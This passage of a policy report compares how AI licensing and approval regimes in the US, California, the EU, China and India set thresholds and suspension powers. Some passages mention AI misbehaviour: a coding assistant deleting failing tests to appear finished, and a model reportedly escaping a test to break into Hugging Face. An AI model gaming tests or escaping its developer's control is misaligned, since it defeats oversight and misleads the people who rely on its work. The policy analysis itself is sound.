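| *Certified Safe* | Models above "some large threshold" of computing power | Left open | Yes, before training and before release | A list of requirements drawn up for each model | Not in its summary |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Systems trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | Congress, on the Energy Secretary's proposal | Yes, if the developer doesn't take part in testing | Taking part and handing over information | None in the bill |
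| FRONTIER Act | Models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | A Commerce Department official, upwards only | It can suspend a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing, then a court once the order is final |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems whose computing cost more than $100 million, at companies earning $500 million a year from them | The Homeland Security Secretary, every year | It can order a shutdown after an incident | A "covered incident" has occurred | Petition within 48 hours, then a federal appeals court |
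| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above $10^{25}$ operations | The European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | No prior approval; it can restrict or recall later | Non-compliance or systemic risk | New assessment after six months; EU courts |

Only the Responsible Advanced AI Act and *Certified Safe* describe approval before release like that required for drugs. The Act, drafted by the Center for AI Policy, included a short form for exempting narrow tools, such as fraud detectors and weather forecasting software, so that the agency wouldn't spend time on them. In *Certified Safe*, a developer that meets the requirements set during training gets a "deployment card" stating the conditions under which it may release the model. The FAA can draw on decades of rules when it settles requirements with an aircraft maker. AI has no comparable rules,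 so a new body would work out most of its real criteria in negotiations with developers, one model at a time.

### California's three versions

The first version of SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division inside California's Department of Technology. The division would have reviewed developers' yearly certifications, advised the attorney general and issued safety standards, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. An early text also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with $10^{26}$ operations in 2024. That would have let the law keep up with more efficient training without amendment, but developers would have had to guess how a model from a past year would have performed.

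In June 2024 the legislature moved the Division to another agency and put it under a five-member board. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the governor would appoint one member each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and the two houses would appoint the others. From 2027 the Division would update the definition of a covered model by regulation each year. It would also charge developers a fee for each certification, set high enough to cover its costs.

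Together, these powers meant that one office would decide who had to pay it. The fee could not exceed the Division's reasonable costs, but in Niskanen's theory an agency wants to increase its costs. The main protection was a floor of $100 million in training costs. The committee told critics that nobody could change the floor "except by future legislative action".

The floor applied to models that a developer trained from scratch, but not to models made by fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data. The Division could have set the threshold for fine-tuned models as low as it liked, so a regulation might have made a small company adapting a large open model into a regulated developer. The final version added a separate floor of $10 million for fine-tuning.

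The committee also said that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime". This fairly described the state's role, since no official would have approved models. But from 2028, the June version would have required developers to get a certificate from an auditor accredited by the Division before releasing a model. Europe certifies pacemakers in much the same way. The legislature replaced the certificate with a yearly audit in the final version.

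The legislature also removed the Division from SB 1047 before the final vote. The Government Operations Agency would have reset the computing threshold, and Inside Global Tech reports that a nine-member board would have had to approve its regulations. If the agency had not acted by January 2027, the threshold would have stayed at $10^{26}$. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* points out that changing the computing threshold could remove an expensive model from the law's scope but never add a cheap one.

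Over several years, the law would nevertheless have covered fewer models of any given size unless the legislature acted. When the price of computing halves, $100 million buys twice as many operations, so a model just above the cost threshold one year could fall below it the next. California would also have adjusted the threshold for inflation, a small change compared with the usual fall in the price of computing.

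Newsom accepted that the risks were real, according to a later account by the Assembly committee. But he objected in his veto message that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The agency could not have met this objection by adjusting the threshold, because the cost floor would still have excluded cheap models.

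California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 with a fixed threshold. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust some definitions by regulation. The legislature removed that power "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's analysis of SB 53, and raised the revenue at which a company counts as large from $100 million to $500 million. The Department of Technology may recommend new definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

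### Federal bills that fix the threshold or give it away

The three federal bills differ widely in how much freedom they give an agency to change its own remit. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Secretary can propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but it takes effect only after Congress passes a joint resolution that becomes law. In the earlier example, where the House, the Senate and the president each preferred a different threshold, an agency could move the threshold anywhere between the lowest and the highest of the three. Under the Act's rule, it could not move a threshold that started in that range, because every change would be worse for at least one of them.

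The Energy Department's remit could still grow through its requests for information. The bill bars a company from releasing a covered system unless it takes part in the testing programme and supplies, on request, any information the programme needs, including the model's weights and training data. It sets no pass mark, so the department could not refuse a model for being dangerous. But a developer that has not yet answered the latest request is not in compliance, and the department decides when to stop asking. An official could therefore block a release without ever recording a refusal, as the regulator in Carpenter's model does. The fine for releasing anyway is at least $1 million a day.

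Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary on a security blog, calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that is certain to turn into active regulation. "Certain" seems too strong, because the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill provides no new money. However, the department would advise Congress each year on how large its own role should become, in a plan for permanent oversight of AI that covers licensing requirements and any new office or funding that might be necessary.

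Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary of commerce can raise the computing threshold but not lower it. The same applies to the revenue and spending figures that decide which developers have extra duties. The under secretary must review the figures at least every two years and publish the reasons for changing them or leaving them alone. A change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The clause giving this power mistakenly refers to definitions by letter, although the bill numbers them. A court could probably work out which definitions are meant, because each letter's place in the alphabet matches a definition's number.

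The under secretary could only raise the thresholds, which would keep the remit from growing through lower thresholds but could let it shrink too far. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary, and a new administration that disliked the law could raise the thresholds until they covered almost nobody. The bill guards against this by requiring thresholds that cover the developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk". Someone who opposed a change could ask a court to enforce that requirement if they could show that the change had harmed them.

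The bill also lets the under secretary define a "substantial modification", an update that requires a developer to publish a new safety report. The theories of bureaucratic growth disagreed about this question. Because developers would need to publish a report and not seek fresh approval, a broad definition would burden them less than it would under a true licence.

The bill would stop states from adding their own duties on developers about disclosure, audits and incident reports concerning catastrophic risk. The clause refers to "an AI model", which suggests that it covers small models too, but the bill defines catastrophic risk as something that only a frontier model can cause, which suggests the opposite. If the under secretary raised the threshold, a judge's reading of the two definitions would therefore decide whether states could impose these duties on developers of the models left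 out. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act draft would have limited the states for only three years, whereas the FRONTIER Act sets no end date.

The AI Kill Switch Act goes furthest in letting an agency change its scope. Homeland Security would have to rewrite the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days of the law's passing and again every year, so the $100 million and $500 million figures in the text are only starting points. It would weigh the burden on small businesses, the need to cover companies whose work could affect national security, and any "other factors as the Secretary determines relevant". The only firm exemption is for personal, academic and non-commercial use.

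*Loper Bright* still allows this kind of delegation, so a court would have little reason to substitute its own definition. Using the power would not be mandate creep in the strict sense, because Congress would have voted for it, but the department's remit could double with little change to the text of the law.

### How the EU AI Act divides the power

The AI Act covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants or judges whether someone should get a loan. An annex lists these uses under eight areas, including education, employment, policing and border control. The Act separately covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for.

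The Commission can add to the high-risk list through a delegated act, a regulation that the EU's legislature has authorised it to make. The new use must fall within one of the eight areas and be at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission could probably add software that prices home insurance, because the annex already lists life and health insurance under essential services. Adding companion chatbots would require new legislation because they fit none of the areas. The Commission can also remove a use if the overall level of protection doesn't fall.

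A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, by contrast, the old threshold stays in place unless Congress acts. But either European institution can stop a delegated act alone, while Congress normally needs both houses and the president to overturn an agency's rule. Parliament and the Council can also revoke the power to adopt delegated acts, which the Act grants for five years at a time.

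Under the European rule, developers make the first decision about whether a listed use is high-risk. A company that thinks its product only does a narrow procedural task can treat it as exempt if it records its reasons, and the authorities can check afterwards. Under American ethics boards, by contrast, researchers usually have to ask before treating their own work as exempt. The European rule means officials don't have to review harmless cases, but some companies will exempt products that shouldn't be exempt.

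The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed this threshold. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission must also amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to keep up with the state of the art.

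The Commission can also designate an individual model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It must consider criteria in another annex, such as the model's size, its test results and whether at least 10,000 business users in the EU have access to it. A designation is not a delegated act, so Parliament and the Council cannot veto it. The Commission can also update the criteria, subject to their scrutiny. A developer can ask for a new assessment six months after the decision and can sue in the EU's courts.

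None of this lets the Commission approve models in advance, so notification under the AI Act is what the first section calls a filing rule. The rule is backed by strong powers. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model after release, and it can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The Commission interprets its own remit

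These duties apply only to general-purpose models, which the Act defines as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition sets no numerical threshold, though the Act's preamble mentions models with at least a billion parameters. In July 2025, two weeks before the duties began, the Commission published guidelines interpreting the definition. The Commission also enforces the duties, so it was interpreting the limits of its own power.

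The Commission chose a test that companies can apply without asking it. A model normally counts if its training used more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Models that pass the test but can only do something narrow, such as transcribing speech, are exceptions. According to the Commission, training a model with a billion parameters takes roughly $10^{23}$ operations.

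The Commission's April consultation draft used $10^{22}$, a threshold ten times lower. Between spring and summer, then, the Commission gave up authority over a large number of small models without a vote in Parliament. This counts against the view that a body interpreting its own remit will always widen it. The Commission had just held a consultation in which companies could complain, and its new office had limited staff. Under Wilson's theory, one would expect such an office to turn down routine work.

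For now, the guidelines also make a company that modifies another's model responsible as the provider of a general-purpose model if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The one-third figure is not in the Act. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would reach it at the time, so this choice also kept its remit small. When the original developer updates its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the duties continue through the model's life.

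The Commission's guidelines don't formally bind anyone, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. But the Court has held in competition cases that the Commission cannot depart from its own published guidelines without good reason, so in practice they constrain the Commission more than the companies. A company that stays just under $10^{23}$ will probably rely on them, and if the Commission wanted to bring its models into scope, it would have to publish a change and justify it. FDA guidance on medical software has a similar effect.

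### Stopping a model without a licence

The two House bills of 2026 let developers release models without permission but give officials emergency power to stop them. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with a biological or cyber weapon that is not publicly available, and a model evading its developer's control. If such a risk is present or impending, the Commerce Secretary can suspend the model's release, development or internal use. The order also covers later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs.

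The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, usually after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days, and bears the burden of justifying the order. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding on current facts.

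Under this bill, a company cannot challenge a provisional order in court unless it claims that the law, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. Once an order is final, a judge can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted nearly three weeks, so a similar order could begin and end before any judge looked at the evidence. If courts treat model weights as speech, this delay in review will be hard to reconcile with *Freedman*, in which the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly.

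The bill would require the Secretary to publish final orders, but provisional orders would go to congressional committees, with a report twice a year. A provisional order that stopped a model for six weeks and then lapsed might therefore never appear in a public count of refusals.

The FRONTIER Act, however, makes this procedure the only way for the federal government, including the president, to limit a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other order made on that ground. The sponsors of the rival bill say that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic (Rep. Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would prevent that, but it would not stop an administration that gave a different reason, such as ordinary trade policy. The company could still argue in court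 that the stated reason was a pretext.

The AI Kill Switch Act would allow an order only after a "covered incident" has happened outside testing. Covered incidents include a model causing ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, and any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. A coding assistant that deletes failing tests to make a program look finished would arguably qualify. The order must be proportionate, which would rule out shutting down a popular product over one bad program, but Homeland Security would decide both what counted as an incident and what was proportionate. The company could petition the department within 48 hours. If the department didn't answer within five days, the petition would count as refused.

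The sponsors say the bill addresses two recent events: Anthropic's models were good enough at hacking to alarm the government, and OpenAI's model broke into the company Hugging Face. Neither clearly fits the bill's definition of an incident. A dangerous capability is not an incident until the model uses it, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test, which the definition excludes unless the escape itself took the model outside the test. Homeland Security would presumably interpret the definition to cover both events, and so would be reading its mandate broadly from the first year, with the sponsors' approval.

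The FRONTIER Act would add a second check for very large developers, who would have to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. California also took up this approach in its 2026 laws. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a loose test. The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had warned the developer. University ethics boards began reviewing harmless interviews partly because they feared federal sanctions, and verifiers would have a similar reason to demand further studies. But they would also have a reason to be lenient, because the developer pays them.

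### Fixed thresholds and adjustable ones

A fixed computing threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, though the halving time could be anywhere from five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a developer could match a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations using a tenth of the computing a little over two years later, and the new model would fall below a legal threshold of $10^{26}$.

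Companies keep spending more, so a fixed compute threshold covers more and more models. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 45 and 148 models would exceed $10^{26}$ operations by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 would exceed the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$. Many of those models would be well behind the frontier by then. A licensing body built for a dozen applications a year would receive far more than it could handle, even if its mandate stayed the same.

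People who defend fixed thresholds mostly care about certainty. If only the legislature can change a threshold, a start-up can plan around it without watching an agency. The Assembly committee used this argument to calm opponents of SB 1047, and the companies that got the attorney general's power struck out of SB 53 evidently agreed. A threshold fixed in statute also suits anyone who distrusts whoever will run the agency, as the delegation formula would predict.

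The case for adjustable scope is that it keeps the law aimed at its purpose. The June version of SB 1047 required the Division to ensure that the definition reflected technological developments and covered the models with the greatest risk of critical harm. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argued that the relationship between computing power and risk changes too fast for a fixed number and proposed thresholds that change with the field. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defended computing power as a first filter because officials can measure it before training ends, but thought that closer tests should decide what a developer must do. *Certified Safe* similarly lists the chance that a computing threshold won't filter out safe models among its five main problems, and recommends that agencies find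 better filters before any scheme begins.

A third option is to set the threshold relative to the best current models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call a system "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would catch about 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. The workload stays stable and no official has to update the threshold. But the body would always have models to review, even if the best models were safe. Models would also leave its remit as they aged, even though they were as dangerous as before.

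Legislators do face a dilemma, but they have options between a fixed threshold and full agency discretion. Most of the risk of creep arises when the agency can lower the threshold, the statute sets no cost or size floor, and the change stands if the legislature does nothing. The AI Kill Switch Act has all three features. SB 1047's final version had a floor, and the EU's high-risk list is limited to eight areas. The FRONTIER Act doesn't allow the threshold to be lowered, which protects small developers but would leave out the cheap, efficient models that Newsom worried about.

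### What the developers asked for

Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted federal rules in 2026, but they asked for different amounts of detail. Anthropic's draft bill sets the same limits as the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53, 50 people or $1 billion. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department must persuade a judge before stopping a model, while under the FRONTIER Act it can stop the model first and face a judge later. A year earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for less. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that he wanted Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish their plans for reducing risk before release.

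Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. That request leaves open who could widen the rules' scope, since the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would both be mandatory national rules and give opposite answers. A large developer has some reason to prefer a high, fixed threshold with tight criteria, because it knows what it will face, but it also has some reason to want smaller rivals covered. OpenAI's public request is not good evidence of which reason weighs more.

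In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, worries about the president's power rather than the agency's. It accepts that the government may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but calls for disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override whenever officials use that power, whatever law they rely on. It describes the two House bills as early attempts at this. The FRONTIER Act meets more of these conditions because it sets an exclusive procedure and requires reports to Congress, but it falls short by allowing 45 days without ordinary court review.

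### Texts and practice

Comparing the texts shows what a body could do on the day the law takes effect, but not how often officials would use a power, how long they would take or whom they would treat leniently. Six of the seven texts have never been in force, so nobody has tested their weak points in a dispute. Bills also change before they pass, as SB 1047 did twice in six months.

The text of a law or order can mislead readers about how free companies are to release AI models. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, expressly creates no licensing requirement, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's models off the market.

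An agency with a broad remit but no new funding, as in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, may end up testing only two models a year. The effect of the EU's $10^{23}$ threshold depends on companies working out for themselves whether they fall below it, and those that conclude they do have no duty to tell the Commission about the calculation.

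## Approval and filing of AI services in China and India

China has checked generative AI services before public launch since 2023, so it has a record of decisions, which the American bills do not. India's IT ministry claimed a similar power over untested models in March 2024 and gave it up two weeks later. In 2026 it was drafting rules that might restore part of that power.

### A filing rule that works as a licence

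China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Seven national authorities issued them jointly, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). The measures cover services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, but not internal research or use. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the system.

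Article 17 puts extra duties on services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The CAC had used that phrase in 2018 rules for online platforms to cover forums, chat groups, short video, live streaming and any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or can mobilise people to act. It isn't obvious that a chatbot fits, since users mostly read its answers alone.

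In practice the test covers almost every public service. *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026) lists translation tools, coding assistants and customer support among the products it may cover. Sabio writes for a consultancy that helps foreign companies enter China, which has some reason to make the rules look broad, but the official lists are broad too. Apps registered in May and June 2026 include a dictionary, a Beijing city hotline, and assistants from a household appliance maker and a hospital of traditional Chinese medicine (Sabio, 2026, *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*). Some of these may have been registered only as a precaution.

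Article 17 requires a security assessment and an "algorithm filing" under rules from 2022. The filing is an ordinary notification. The company files within ten working days after its service starts, and the authority has 30 working days to issue a number or explain what is missing. For generative services, the CAC added another procedure, usually called large model filing, which Article 17 doesn't mention. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes the result as a de facto dual registration system.

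In China, companies must file large models before launching them. A company that receives no response has to wait, so the filing is a licence despite its name. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also reads Article 17 as requiring providers to pass an assessment before deployment.

### Who decides

A company that trains, fine-tunes or hosts its own model applies to the cyberspace office of its province. It submits its safety assessment, information about its training data, its user agreement, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The provincial office checks the file, tests the model and passes the case to the CAC in Beijing, which makes the final decision.

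If an app only calls a model that another company has already filed, the local office registers the app and issues a launch number without a full review of the model's training. This keeps hundreds of simple products away from the central office. It also makes the app's legal position depend on the other company's filing, so Sabio advises developers to verify the model's exact status before building on it.

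### The model's refusals and the authority's

The security assessment follows the Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services, a technical document of February 2024 that became the basis of a national standard in 2025. Its appendix lists 31 risks, and *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) describes them as ranging from promoting ethnic hatred to gender discrimination. Under the 2024 document, the company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Testers put at least 1,000 of these, chosen at random, to the service, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable.

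Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test whether the model refuses the right questions. It must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. With the minimum sample of 300, it fails if it answers 16 forbidden questions or refuses 16 permitted ones. The permitted bank must include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a model cannot pass by refusing every political question.

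Officials may want much more than the written minimum. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline.

All these percentages describe the model, not how many applicants the authority turns away. If anything, a published pass mark should lower the refusal rate, because a company can test its model privately and apply only once it passes.

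### More than 1,200 filings and no refusal rate

China publishes no refusal rate for AI services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reports only the services that complete the process, not how many applied, failed, withdrew or were still waiting.

The latest counts come from a notice by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The summer counts come from two Yicai news briefs on earlier notices, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The CAC announced the end-of-2024 totals in January 2025. The second row below is the difference between published totals.

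| Period | Services filed with the CAC | Apps registered locally | Filed in total | Registered in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 to December 2024 | 302 | 105 | 302 | 105 |
| January 2025 to April 2026 | 566 | 425 | 868 | 530 |
| May and June 2026 | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July and August 2026 | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September and October 2026 | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

Filings rose from an average of about 71 every two months in 2025 and early 2026 to 133 in September and October. Registrations more than tripled between early summer and autumn. Neither increase shows that officials became more lenient, because the figures count only successful applications. The 133 filings could have come from 140 applicants or 1,000. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that the totals don't equal the number of models or companies,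 and that China had more than 700 million users of generative AI by the end of June. Shanghai's list, which reached 211 services on 3 August according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026), also leaves out unsuccessful applications.

The CAC recorded a change to only one existing filing in September and October, although developers update their models often. Either most updates don't require a new decision, or companies file major updates as new services, which would inflate the total number of filings.

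Information about failed applications comes from journalists. In July 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company's model had failed on its first attempt, for reasons that weren't clear. The company asked its peers what to change, guessed, and passed on the second attempt, after months. This single case doesn't show how long approval usually takes or how many attempts it usually requires. The official count records a company that passes on its second attempt as one success and leaves out a company that gives up after its first.

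Officials also remove products that never applied. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes a national campaign in 2025 whose first phase targeted unfiled models. By June, platforms working under Shanghai's cyberspace office had taken down more than 2,700 AI agents for various violations. That is more than twice the number of services the CAC had filed nationally by October 2026, although one user can build a simple agent in an afternoon.

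### From recommendation feeds to artificial companions

The filing duty began in 2022 with recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in a feed. Rules on "deep synthesis" extended it to AI-generated images, video and voices, and the 2023 measures extended it to language models. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024) points out that the 2023 measures also inherited a power to inspect algorithms from the earlier rules. The measures also let officials act against foreign services that break Chinese law. By the summer of 2026 the CAC was counting models that run on phones separately. It counted seven in July and August and three more in the next two months.

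China's rules on human-like interaction services, which imitate a person's character and form an emotional bond with the user, took effect on 15 July 2026. The December 2025 draft called for a security assessment when such a service launched and again when it reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Shanghai officials had already summoned the makers of a companion app, Zhumengdao, in June 2025 because its characters produced vulgar content.

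ByteDance and Alibaba were switching off their humanlike custom AI agents before new rules took effect, the *South China Morning Post* reported in July 2026 (*ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*). The CAC's notice for September and October listed one human-like service among its new filings, though that category may not include companion apps that had filed earlier as ordinary generative services. Still, the withdrawn products are the least visible kind of informal refusal, because no regulator had to decide on them.

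It is less clear whether the regime covers AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) treats agents as overlapping with generative services and therefore subject to the same assessment. It also describes a mandatory safety standard for agents that is still in preparation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the regime doesn't cover agents at all. The two papers probably address different aspects of agents. An agent offered to the public that writes text needs a filing for that text, but the filing rules don't cover its actions, such as spending the user's money.

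China's national legislature has decided very little about how AI services are approved and filed. The State Council, China's cabinet, has had a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plan since 2023, but none had been enacted by October 2026. The legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 to call, in very general terms, for more monitoring of AI risks. A 2025 draft on ethics review would require a second review by experts for projects on a list, which ministries could adjust as needed.

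Most of the growth is mandate creep by the definition this report uses for American agencies. The label fits China less well, because the central government expects ministries to write binding rules and nobody has suggested that the CAC acted against the government's wishes. There is also little sign that a court has ruled on what "social mobilisation capacity" covers, so the CAC's interpretation stands.

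### A political test written into the law

The 2023 measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The first group of risks in the security requirements covers content that violates these values, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. Mondaq reports that a 2025 standard guide on emergencies classifies a serious violation as a major incident, as it does a large data leak. A provider must report the violation at once if, for example, it affects more than 10,000 users.

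When the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) rejects a model for criticising the Communist Party, it is applying its legal criteria. Vetting would be politicised if officials held up a developer because its chief executive had criticised a minister, but cited a safety test as the reason. An American court would almost certainly strike down China's criterion as a licensing requirement for speech, but the court could identify the criterion because it is explicit.

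Because the political criterion is openly stated, applicants can prepare for it by putting the forbidden topics in their test bank and training the model to decline them. Officials could still covertly favour some applicants. "Harmony" can cover nearly anything, and if officials give no clear reason, as the Hangzhou company found, an applicant can't tell whether its model failed or its owners had annoyed somebody. Critics of American vetting can at least compare a decision with the stated criteria, but China's criteria are so broad that officials could justify a biased decision and an honest one with the same words.

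### India's two-week permission rule

On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) told online platforms to get the government's permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Permitted models would also need a label warning that their answers might be wrong, according to Computer Weekly's *Indian government issues advisory to mitigate AI risks*. A general election was weeks away, and Google had just apologised for what its Gemini chatbot had said about the prime minister, Narendra Modi.

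The advisory set no size threshold. As companies tried to work out whether it applied to them, a minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said it was aimed at "significant platforms" and that start-ups didn't need permission. Those limits came from his explanation, so he could have changed them just as easily. Mint's *Fear of AI surfaces government’s controlling tendencies in its latest policy* reported that the advisory had sent shockwaves through Indian business.

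The advisory's legal basis was also weak. India's Information Technology Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post, provided the platforms take due care, and the ministry presented following the advisory as part of that duty. The Act does not create a permit for AI models. On 15 March the ministry issued a new advisory that dropped the permission requirement but kept the labelling requirement. No court had ruled, so it's hard to say whether the legal weakness, the protests or the approaching election mattered most.

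The rest of the advisory lasted longer. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India* explains that labelling AI-generated content became mandatory on 20 February 2026, when the ministry amended its IT rules. Draft rules from the same year would go further by requiring platforms to follow the ministry's advisories, guidelines and codes of practice or risk losing their protection from liability, according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026). Each advisory would have to be in writing and state its legal basis and whom it covers.

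If that rule had existed in 2024, the ministry could have backed its permission requirement with a real penalty, and the platforms would have had to challenge the stated legal basis instead of complaining. The rule was still a draft in July 2026.

### The drafts of late 2026

On 30 October 2026 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published a draft handbook on DEPA, a framework for sharing data for AI training that includes approval before deployment. Hospitals, banks and public agencies would let developers train models on their data inside secure computing environments. Lexplosion Solutions' *MeitY Introduces Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture (DEPA) For AI Training* (2026) reports that these models would have to pass tests for bias, security and explainability before even a pilot release, and that a government authority could suspend or revoke activities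 that broke the rules.

The scheme applies only to models that developers train through the framework, so a company that uses other data wouldn't need the certificate. Lawyers and journalists disagree on who would issue it. Abrar, in *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy*, assigns the task to the government authority, while Lexplosion Solutions lists it among the duties of a body made up of data providers, developers, experts and civil society.

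The fear that such a scheme will turn into licensing is reasonable if India's hospitals and banks come to share data only through DEPA, because a medical or lending model would then in practice need the government's certificate. iSPIRT's *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy* argues instead that shared safeguards spare small developers a cost only large ones can bear. iSPIRT, a technology think tank, helped write the handbook and calls it a draft for discussion. The critics the paper answers mostly object that the framework neglects individual consent and isn't new. Licensing has been a bigger worry in the debate over India's general AI law.

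India has moved slowly toward an AI law. In November 2025 the IT ministry published non-binding guidelines, and an official told Mint (*India unveils landmark AI governance guidelines*) that India should avoid a new AI law unless it was absolutely necessary. By June 2026 officials were planning a framework with emergency powers to stop a particular AI tool, according to Business Standard's *On the anvil*. Aryan's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* reported that the IT minister promised a consultation paper on 8 October, to be released within 30 days. The ministry would still use that paper to ask who should regulate AI, according to Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*.

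Reports from November conflict on how far the government had got. NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch*, which relies on unnamed sources, reported that a draft law was in its final stages and that separate safety requirements were under consideration for the most powerful models. NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute* reported that the consultation paper was still being vetted internally and that officials wanted to rely on existing laws where they could. The second account fits the missed deadline better.

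Not everyone in Indian industry opposes approval. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing company AiEnsured, told Shinde (2026), in *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test*, that frontier AI needs an independent regulator able to delay a release. AiEnsured would probably gain customers under such a regulator.

### How far two countries can take the argument

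China's record is good evidence that an approval body can handle a large volume of AI services without stopping the industry. It is much weaker evidence about how much harm the approval process does, because there is no count of abandoned products and no similar country without the rule to compare. Chinese developers also had a huge home market and strong state support, either of which could hide the damage from a slow or arbitrary review.

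The filings also provide little information about frontier risks. The Chinese tests mostly cover the content a service gives the public, while a licensing body for frontier models would have to test whether a model can break into computers or help someone make a weapon. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* argues that the existing assessments could be extended to such threats, but reviewers who can recognise a forbidden answer about history may not be able to assess a cyberattack.

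India's permission rule didn't last long enough to produce a record of decisions. But it shows that a ministry can claim a licensing power through an advisory, without a new law, and that companies may get the requirement withdrawn without going to court. The largest platforms had bargaining power because India wanted their services, while a small developer facing the same demand alone might have complied.

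## The United States review of frontier models in 2026

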